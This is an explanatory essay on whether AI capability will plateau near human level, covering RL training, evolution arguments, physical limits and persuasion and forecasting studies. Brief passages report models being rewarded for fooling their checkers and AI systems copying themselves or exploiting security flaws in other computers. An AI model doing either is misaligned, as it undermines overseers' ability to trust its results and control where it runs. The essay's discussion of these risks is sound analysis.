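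In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught one model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, another by working backwards, and a third to use either method at random. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the third model scored above 95% because it had learned which method suited which puzzle. The other two stalled at about 60% and 50%, and neither developed the method it hadn't been taught.

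One possible reason is that a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, because every reward then equals the mean and the formula gives every attempt an advantage of zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model would have to learn from exactly these problems to extend its range. In each of three rounds, they gave each model worked solutions to a few problems at or just past the edge of its ability, then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points.

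Of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. But the trained models failed 38 problems that the base models had solved, which left 350 unsolved in total. Because the worked solutions came from a teacher, this experiment does not show that a model can extend its range on its own.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to extend models' abilities without a teacher. They pretrained very small models on invented problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 (the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts) on problems of that length. But practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally,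 raised pass@128 by up to 42% on problems longer than any in pretraining. Practice on problems far beyond the model's ability did not have this effect.

This resolves much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming problems, which pretraining already covers well, so their models had less room to learn something new. ProRL, a 2025 study that Cai and colleagues cite, also found that longer, carefully controlled training can extend a model's range. A model that keeps practising on problems slightly beyond its current ability might improve a great deal. AlphaGo Zero did this automatically, because its opponent was always as good as it was.

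It is less clear whether language models can invent new methods this way, though they can learn to combine skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on pairs of linked problems raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 58% to 78%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, similarly found that models trained on a number puzzle could build solutions with structures that were not in their training, an improvement that pass@k does not show. But *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and that accuracy stayed near zero in most cases that needed a new strategy. These were fairly small models with short training, so the results may not hold for the largest systems.

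On long tasks, the distinction between ability and reliability also matters less than it seems. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. The model could already do each step, but now it can complete a proof that was practically impossible for it before. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain the right answer, given an astronomical number of attempts.

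A model could go well beyond human level even if reinforcement learning only made it more reliable. Models could not have copied the mathematical results of 2026, such as the Navier–Stokes proof that Genewein and colleagues mention, because no one had written them down before.

### When checking is slow, costly or unreliable

Learning from results depends on the checker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes exact checkers, such as proof checkers and software tests, from learned ones, which are models trained to grade answers. Some systems use both, for example by running a program's tests and then having a model judge its style.

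Exact checkers make it practical to test huge numbers of attempts. If a mathematician had spent an hour checking each of AlphaProof's 100 million proofs, the job would have taken about 50,000 working years. But many important tasks have no quick check. A company may need years to find out whether its strategy worked, and even then its success may have been luck. Experts may never agree on whether a legal judgment or a work of history is good.

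Unreliable checkers harm training most on hard problems. Suppose a checker approves every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. On problems where the model is right half the time, 95% of the approved answers are right. On problems where it is right 1% of the time, only 17% of the approved answers are right, so training mostly rewards mistakes. A checker that works well while a model is learning what people already know could therefore fail when the model moves on to harder questions.

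Training can also make the errors worse, because a model earns the same reward for fooling the checker as for doing the task. Bengio and colleagues compare fooling the checker to finding loopholes in a law. They warn that a system with more computing power can exploit smaller ambiguities in its goal. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

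Silver and Sutton argue that relying on human graders usually creates an "impenetrable ceiling" on a system's performance, because the system cannot discover a better strategy if the graders fail to appreciate it. The ceiling is probably higher than that phrase suggests.

People can often recognise good work they could not have done themselves. Someone who cannot bake can still tell which of two cakes tastes better. The limit is then the best result people can recognise, which may be well above the best they can produce. This limit is lower in fields where judging work takes nearly as much expertise as doing it.

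Silver and Sutton use a similar cake example to distinguish an expert who judges a recipe in advance from a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was good. The eater's feedback measures a consequence, so an AI trained on it can be rewarded for a recipe that no expert would have approved. They propose training AI on many such consequences, including exam results, heart rate and the measured strength of a new material, and using feedback from users to correct the choice of measures. This would let AI learn more tasks from results, but the results would not arrive any sooner. Exam scores and heart rates are also imperfect measures of education and health, so Goodhart's law would still apply.

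### Open-ended work

If progress depends on checking results, AI may far surpass people on tasks where results are easy to check and stay closer to human level on other tasks. Its abilities would then be uneven, and AI as a whole would not level off at a single point.

The history of training on open-ended work broadly fits this account. For tasks such as conversation and advice, developers have long used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Silver and Sutton credit this method with rapid progress across a wide range of tasks. But they think that in the move to human data and human judgement, AI systems lost the ability to discover new knowledge, as AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero did when it found new strategies in chess and Go. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise links the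 success of the newer methods to their focus on tasks with verifiable rewards. We would also expect the gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe between verifiable and open-ended tasks.

None of this separates the effect of checking from other possible causes. Tasks that are easy to check also tend to be well defined, be done entirely on a computer and have many worked examples online, each of which would help a model on its own. Skills learned on verifiable tasks may also carry over to other tasks. For example, a model that learns to detect its own mistakes in mathematics might detect more of its mistakes in a business plan.

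Forecasting does not fit neatly with the idea that AI does well at tasks that are easy to check. Outcomes can take months to arrive, yet AI overtook the general public and then roughly caught up with the superforecasters' earlier scores. Old questions with known outcomes may provide quick checks, as long as the model has not already learned the answers. But it is easy to decide afterwards that any task AI does well must have been easy to check. A fairer test would first rank tasks by how hard they are to check, and only then measure how well AI performs on them.

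## What evolution suggests about how far AI can go

Natural selection also works from results instead of examples. Organisms that cope well leave more offspring, and after about four billion years this process had produced people, without a designer or a teacher. This history suggests that machines can reach human level too. Whether it is also evidence about going beyond that level depends on why evolution has not produced anything more intelligent than people.

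### If evolution could do it

The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the argument in *The Singularity* (2010) with two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical processes. The second is that if evolution could do that, people can probably do it before long, because engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries, and thought human-level AI somewhat more likely than not before 2100. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

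Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. In one, engineers re-run evolution on computers, though a straightforward copy would need more computing power than even a century of hardware progress was likely to supply. In the other, engineers can use any method, and evolution's success only shows that the problem is not extremely hard. Both versions assume that human intelligence was not a fluke.

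That assumption is harder to defend than it looks, because we would find that intelligence had evolved on our planet however unlikely that was. Suppose intelligent life evolves either on half of all planets with life or on one in a million. If the universe is big enough, intelligent observers will exist in both cases, and all of them will live on planets where intelligence evolved. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

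How much it weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that group finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, so finding that it evolved on yours doesn't change the odds that it evolves easily. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for theories with more observers in them. If intelligence evolves on half of all planets under one theory and on one in a million under another, the first theory has 500,000 times as many observers, so even odds between them become 500,000 to 1 in favour of easy evolution.

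The self-indication assumption therefore saves the argument, but it does so by drawing such a strong conclusion from one's own existence that almost no other evidence could outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom consider the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000. Even if all other evidence made this a trillion trillion times likelier than easy evolution, someone who accepted the assumption should be willing to bet ten billion dollars to win a cent that the hypothesis is false.

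### Evidence from octopuses and crows

Without the self-indication assumption, we need evidence that the selection effect does not distort. Our existence guarantees that everything necessary for human intelligence evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of it evolved elsewhere. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore informative.

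The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too. One named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Intelligence also evolved in elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago. If going from a worm's nervous system to this kind of intelligence took extraordinary luck, we would not expect it to have happened several times on one planet.

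This evidence doesn't show how likely nervous systems were to evolve, or whether other lineages could reach human-level intelligence. All these animals inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor. Nervous systems evolved only once, so their evolution could have been arbitrarily unlikely. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, developed separately in many lineages, but they all use proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had. No lineage but ours has reached human level, and a crow's brain might work in a way that cannot be extended that far, much as a chess program cannot be extended into a scientist.

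Timing helps with the second gap. Call a step in evolution "hard" if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the rare planets where n hard steps all happen in time, the chance that they are finished once a fraction f of the habitable period has passed is roughly

P = fⁿ

Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, if the expanding Sun makes the planet uninhabitable in 1.1 billion years. Suppose human intelligence required seven hard steps, each unlikely to happen in the time available. If all seven happened within the habitable period, the chance that they were complete by the 80% mark is 0.8⁷, or 21%. With 30 hard steps, the chance is only 0.1%, so the path to human intelligence probably did not include dozens of them.

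On planets where intelligence evolves, the hard steps tend to be spread across the whole time available. At most one is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, though that step could still have been very hard. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence may usually take far longer to evolve than a planet lasts, because if it usually evolved quickly, we should not find ourselves arriving so late.

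Convergent evolution therefore restores much of the argument for the steps from simple nervous systems to clever animals, but less of it for the steps before and after. This may be enough for AI, because engineers do not have to repeat every step evolution took. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell, and simple artificial neurons are easy to program.

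The question also matters less than it did in 2012. AI systems now prove new theorems and score about as well as superforecasters did in 2024. These results are direct evidence, unaffected by the selection effect, that engineers can produce at least some of the abilities in question.

### Why evolution stopped where it did

Nothing on Earth has evolved to be cleverer than people, which might suggest that human level is close to a limit. However, Chalmers doesn't find it very plausible that we are as intelligent as any system could be, or that we are at a local maximum, from which no easy path leads higher.

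There is a simpler explanation for why we see no species more intelligent than humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans took over as the dominant tool-users and drove many species extinct, including all the other hominids. Once a species can build a technological civilisation, it changes the world within a few thousand years, which is too little time for evolution to make it much more intelligent. We should therefore expect the first such species to have close to the minimum intelligence that a civilisation requires, which could be far below the maximum possible.

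Brains also have to satisfy requirements that have little to do with thinking.

| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 watts, from food | Up to a gigawatt in the largest data centres |
| Size | Has to fit in a skull, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal | Can fill a building, or several |
| Speed of parts | Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second | Chips run at billions of cycles a second |
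| Making another | Nine months, then about 20 years of upbringing | Copying a file |

A brain runs on 20 watts, so a gigawatt would power 50 million brains. This shows how much more power an engineer can use than a brain does, if the results are worth the electricity. Computers using a gigawatt couldn't necessarily do the thinking of 50 million people, because brains do a great deal with each watt.

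The difference in speed between AIs and people is also easy to overstate. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, writes that microprocessors are a million to a billion times faster than neurons, so an AI might have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second. But a brain runs billions of neurons at once, while a chip may need billions of operations to produce one word. A language model that writes 75 words a second is 30 times as fast as a person speaking at 150 words a minute, which is a big advantage but far less than a million times.

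Some people argue that brains are already close to a biological optimum, so the drawbacks of almost any change that made us more intelligent would outweigh the benefits. Smaller neurons would fit more processing into the skull, but they would misfire more often. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster but take up space that could have held more neurons. A bigger brain needs more food and takes longer to mature, and an animal that is likely to die young benefits less from the extra learning.

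This could be true without limiting machines, because an optimum depends on costs. Suppose the benefit of a brain of size x is √x, so that each increase in size helps less than the last, and the cost is c for each unit of size. The net benefit is

√x − c·x

which is highest when x = 1/(4c²). If c is 0.05, the best size is 100 and the benefit from intelligence is 10. If c falls to 0.005, the best size is 10,000 and the benefit is 100. The numbers are invented, but the point is general. Evolution could have found the best possible brain for an ape that gathers its own food, and a machine with a cheap power supply would still have a different optimum.

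The argument does have some force against attempts to improve people. Chalmers expects that brain enhancement would eventually be limited by the speed of biological processing and perhaps by the brain's architecture. He contrasts this with extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning seems to be extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer, whereas getting better at ordinary reproduction does not produce more intelligent children.

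None of this refutes Chollet, whose proposed bound on intelligence would apply to machines as well as brains. But the history of evolution doesn't support the idea that we are near that bound. A claim that biology has a lasting advantage also need not imply a ceiling on AI. *The human biological advantage over AI* (Stewart, 2024) argues that only beings with a central nervous system can feel the consequences of their actions, and that this makes people better qualified to lead, but it accepts that AI may become more capable than people on almost every measure.

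### The advantages of being digital

A machine that thought no better than a person would still have other advantages. Genewein and colleagues list six that grow as computers improve. An AI can take in and produce information faster, and today's language models can already read several books in seconds. Its internal processing can also speed up or follow more lines of thought in parallel. Its working memory can be far larger than ours. It can move to a better computer, perhaps even while running. Its owners can copy it perfectly, along with everything it has learned, and pause it or restore it from a backup. The copies can share their experience directly.

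People have nothing like this last ability. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each practise on a different problem. A training program can average the changes to their parameters and apply the result to every copy, so each benefits from all 1,000 problems. If 1,000 medical students each saw a different patient, they would have to share what they learned by describing the cases to each other, and would lose a lot of detail. But averaging works best when the copies are very similar, and similar copies probably share blind spots. Genewein and colleagues also note that a learner can't always learn to make good decisions from a record of someone else's actions alone.

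Digital systems also have disadvantages. Analogue computation, which works with continuous physical quantities instead of ones and zeros, could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues also report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that humans have benefited from slow speech because exchanging so little information forces us to build rich mental models of the world and each other. A machine with a faster connection might never need to build them. Training on human text seems to give AI many of our abstractions anyway, but it is unclear whether this is enough.

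### Selection among AI systems

Evolution offers evidence about what is possible, and AI systems may themselves evolve. Hendrycks argues that natural selection can occur outside biology wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems differ in their abilities and goals. Developers build new versions from old ones, reusing designs and data even when they train a model from scratch. Companies copy the products that succeed. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for faster and more secure browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft then built its replacement on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

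The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average = [cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)] / average w

Here z is an individual's trait, w is the number of successors it has, and Δz is the difference in the trait between the individual and its successors. The covariance, cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more successors. E is the average over all individuals.

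Suppose two AI models are equally common and score 60 and 80 on a test, for an average of 70. Companies make one new copy of the weaker model for every three of the stronger one. The copies average (60 + 3 × 80)/4 = 75, so selection has added 5 points. If developers also improve each copy by 4 points, the average rises to 79. The covariance term accounts for the 5 points and the other term for the 4.

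In biology, offspring differ from their parents largely because of random mutations and the shuffling of genes, so adaptation depends mostly on selection. Developers, by contrast, can change a model on purpose. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, points out that evolving AI could inherit what earlier systems learned and improve by design. Generations could also be far shorter. Hendrycks suggests that AI might go through several within minutes.

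AI systems might eventually make these changes themselves. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) presents a model in which people decide which lineages get computing power, while the AI systems determine what their descendants are like. In terms of the Price equation, people would control w and the AI systems would control Δz.

The equation contains nothing specific to human-level ability. If more capable systems always attract more users, selection will keep raising ability past the human level. But selection favours whatever helps a system spread, which may not be intelligence. If most customers only need a model that scores 80 on a test, one that scores 95 but costs ten times as much may lose to it. Many animals do well with small brains for much the same reason.

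### Evolution as a way of writing programs

Engineers can avoid this problem by selecting for exactly the ability they want. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, does this with computer programs. It starts with a working program and an automatic way to score it. A language model proposes changes based on some of the best versions so far. AlphaEvolve runs and scores the new versions, adds the good ones to its collection, and repeats the process.

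Genewein and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve with faster ways of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) and with improvements to circuits in production chips. The usual method of multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen published a technique that takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. Large matrices can be divided into small blocks, so the saving compounds.

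AlphaEvolve avoids some of the waste that Shulman and Bostrom describe in natural selection. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and it cannot use the effect of one mutation to predict the effect of a similar one. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to suggest changes to programs, and because the model was trained on a great deal of code, it can make such predictions. If one in a million random changes improved a program, but one in 100 of the model's suggestions did, the model would need 10,000 times fewer attempts to find an improvement.

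The method still depends on a good automatic score. More recent work has applied selection to ideas that are harder to check. Genewein and colleagues mention tournaments between AI agents' hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. A tournament can quickly pick out the most promising ideas, but only experiments can show whether a drug works.

### Breeders and competitors

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI evolution resembles breeding more than evolution in the wild, as long as developers decide which systems to copy. They are responding to Hendrycks, who expects selection to produce selfish AI that seeks power. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI to dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. Boudry accepts that evolution in general is powerful, and Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) calls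 natural selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as much as in living things. But Boudry argues that AI developers are selecting for other traits.

Hendrycks replies, in effect, that competition limits what developers can choose. Early programs such as Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect. Developers moved to deep learning because it performed better, even though they understood the resulting systems less well. A company that kept to the older approach would have fallen behind. Similarly, a company that stopped at human level would lose customers to one that kept going, if customers wanted the extra ability. Governments or an agreement between companies could remove some of this pressure, and Hendrycks accepts that enough coordination could prevent natural selection from taking over.

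This dispute is mostly about what AI systems will want. Breeders who want capable AI would push it past human level as surely as an unregulated market would, so Boudry's objection gives no reason to expect a plateau. Developers could use their control to stop at some level, but the plateau would then result from their decision rather than from a limit on the technology.

Developers' control may also be incomplete. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry contrast "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because developers judge complex systems by their behaviour and can easily miss rare failures. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of finding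 no failures, but the system would fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not cause this behaviour, but they think it could lead to an ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot act on the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

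Uncontrolled evolution of AI systems would be dangerous, but it would not necessarily produce superintelligence. Being large would have disadvantages for AI systems that had to find their own computing power, as it does for animals. Earth has about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and other simple single-celled organisms, but fewer than 10¹⁰ people. An ecosystem of AI systems might likewise consist mostly of small programs that need few resources to copy.

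## Limits on what any intelligence can do

Evolution probably did not reach the upper limit of intelligence, but there are limits that no engineer could get past. For example, no signal travels faster than light, and no computer program can answer every mathematical question. These limits support the claim that AI will level off near human intelligence only if some of them lie near human level.

### The top of the scale

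In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that has a maximum. It applies to any agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, and it averages the agent's performance over every task that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π. Each environment μ consists of a simulated world and a rule for rewarding the agent, and the sum covers all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

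Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.4 in the other would score 0.8/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.113. An agent that earned 0.6 and 1.0 would score 0.106. The first agent would count as more intelligent, although its unweighted average is lower.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment it might be in, with simpler ones more likely. After each observation, it lowers the probability of the environments that fit badly, then takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use AIXI as the upper end of their scale of machine intelligence. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to run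 infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. Real programs can approximate it and get better with more computing power, but the simplest versions need vastly more power for each small gain.

The same theory limits how quickly anything can learn. Suppose a sequence of yes-or-no events follows a rule that takes a 100-bit program to write down. A predictor could give every possible program a weight of 2^(−length) and always choose the answer predicted by the programs with most of the weight. Each time that answer is wrong, it discards the programs that predicted it, which removes at least half the remaining weight. The true program starts with a weight of 2^(−100) and is never discarded, so the total can halve at most 100 times. The predictor therefore makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

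This is close to what Chollet meant by an optimality bound on intelligence, and it suggests he is right that one exists. But the theory doesn't show that people are near it. Nobody can calculate a person's score, and the scale has no step or gap at human level. It may also be the wrong scale. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that an average over all computable worlds may not matter much for a system that has to work in ours, and that an environment's complexity depends partly on the programming language used to measure it.

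### Physics, logic and computing time

Genewein and colleagues also list several physical limits. Standard figures show how far brains are from three of them.

| Limit | Maximum | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | Signals travel at 300,000 km a second | The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 0.12 km a second |
| Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit | 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at room temperature | Perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, though estimates vary widely |
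| Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation | About 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram | Nowhere near |

The second comparison is rough because a brain operation may erase many bits. But even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the brain would still use thousands of times the minimum energy.

Logical limits apply to both people and machines. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, a program could run it on the program's own code and then do the opposite of what it predicted, making the prediction wrong. People have no known method that avoids this problem. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate, which might give people an ability that machines lack. Most researchers, however, assume that computers can in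 principle simulate any physical process.

Other problems are solvable but take too long. If every extra item in a scheduling problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more items in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. This would also be true for a superintelligence. However, these limits usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and approximate answers to ordinary cases often take much less work. Many of the limits are also unproved. Complexity theorists often assume the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that the work needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems produced candidate refutations of this hypothesis in 2026.

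Occasionally a limit lies close to what people have already achieved. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a computational neuroscientist, gives the example of sorting a list, where the largest gains came early. Bubble sort, a method from 1956, needs about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items. Quicksort, from 1959, needs about 25 million on average. No method based on comparisons can average fewer than about 18.5 million, so even a superintelligence could save only about a quarter of quicksort's comparisons. Mathematicians can calculate this minimum for sorting, but nobody has a similar calculation for doing science or running a company.

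Waiting for experiments is a more practical constraint. If a research project takes two years of thinking and three years of experiments, a system that thinks instantly would still need three years. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the game program AlphaZero, which needed only hours of practice, with self-driving cars, which needed more than two decades. Both improved through repeated practice, but a car practises on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Such delays could produce a soft ceiling in fields that depend on slow experiments. They would not hold AI exactly at human level, because human researchers have to wait for the same experiments.

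### Where better thinking gains little

Some events are so unpredictable that a far more intelligent forecaster would do only slightly better. The weather is a familiar example, because small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow quickly. As a rough model, suppose the error doubles every day:

error after t days = e · 2ᵗ

where e is the error in today's measurements. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some threshold T, it stays useful for log₂(T/e) days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides e by 1,000 and adds log₂ 1,000, or about 10 days. Measuring a million times more precisely adds only 20. Intelligence helps even less than this if it comes without better instruments, because a perfect reasoner with today's measurements would still start from today's error.

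*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* uses the weather in arguing that AI probably has an upper limit of roughly a very intelligent person who knows everything humanity knows. Its reasons are that the world is unpredictable and new knowledge is slow to gather. But the weather is a poor example of a limit at human level. Someone looking at the sky can say little about the day after tomorrow, while computer forecasts are useful for a week or more. Unpredictability limits these forecasts too, but at a level far beyond what unaided people can do. One commenter on the essay agreed that progress would follow an S-shaped curve, but expected it to "top out at far stronger than human level".

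Political and economic events pose a similar problem. Suppose the best probability anyone could give for an event is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

and one who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. In general, if the best probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first part is error that no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's own error, which becomes small when squared. A superintelligence could therefore score almost the same as a decent human forecaster.

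That small difference can still be valuable. If a betting market charges 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens, someone who knows the true chance is 70% makes an average profit of 10 cents per contract, a 17% return.

The unavoidable part also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose better research could divide a set of events that each seem 70% likely into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance of happening and one with a 45% chance. The average is still 70%, but the best possible score improves from 0.21 to 0.15. Events that look random to one forecaster may be partly predictable to another, so it is hard to establish that people are near the limit without first seeing whether something else can beat them.

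### Are people already near the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable claim of this kind. They think human abilities come mostly from tools and knowledge rather than biology, so the right comparison is between AI and people who use AI. They see speed as our main biological handicap. It decides games such as chess but matters little in most real work, and where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build automatic tools for the fast parts. They therefore expected AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. Their prediction about geopolitical forecasting applied this view, and they made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

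A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, treats both predictions as false or soon to be false. The evidence is strong on persuasion in general but much less clear on the specific predictions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI, a human persuader, or a chatbot that discussed something non-political, without telling them whether their partner was human.

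The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for about eight hours of coaching, with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in agreement, compared with the non-political chat | AI's lead |
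|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average. This lead would not have been possible if trained people had been close to the limit of persuasion.

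The reason for the AI's lead is more favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Under these limits, the AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, those that made more claims persuaded more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

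So the AI won because it was fast, as a chess computer does, though one might not have expected speed to matter so much in this task. AI and the best humans tied once they had to work at the same pace, which gives some support to the idea of convergence. But the slowed AI was still following instructions to persuade by providing information, which suits long messages, and a different strategy might have worked better in short ones. There is also no reason to slow an AI down outside an experiment.

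In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. This shows that the AI's advantage extends to actions, but it does not test the prediction about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that small gifts to charity are a poor test because people often make them voluntarily. None of these experiments involved trying to talk someone into a seriously harmful choice.

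Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The participants were paid volunteers typing to strangers, so a trusted friend or an experienced negotiator in the same room might do better than any of these groups.

### AI against the best forecasters

The prediction about forecasting has held up better so far. AI has matched the superforecasters' earlier scores on ForecastBench, which falls short of meaningfully outperforming them. Metaculus compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by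 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Other comparisons are less controlled. In 2025, Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he wrote that they were close. At the time, bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament, including first. One company founder told Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and Alexander believes the claim. If the profits came from skill, the AI was beating the combined judgement of many people with money at stake, which is close to the kind of human team that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. But founders whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about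 it.

The gap between people and bots on Metaculus closed quickly and then almost stopped moving. Perhaps both are near the limit of what anyone can predict, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Or perhaps AI is overtaking people, and two seasons happened to fall when the two were about equal. A few more seasons should help show which explanation is right. Another test would be to average the two teams' forecasts. If the average were much more accurate than either team alone, neither could have been near the limit.

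### Arguments that machines cannot reach human level

Some philosophers and scientists argue that AI will stop below human level. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend a strong version of this view. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
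2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough.
5. Human-level AI is therefore impossible, and so is anything beyond it.

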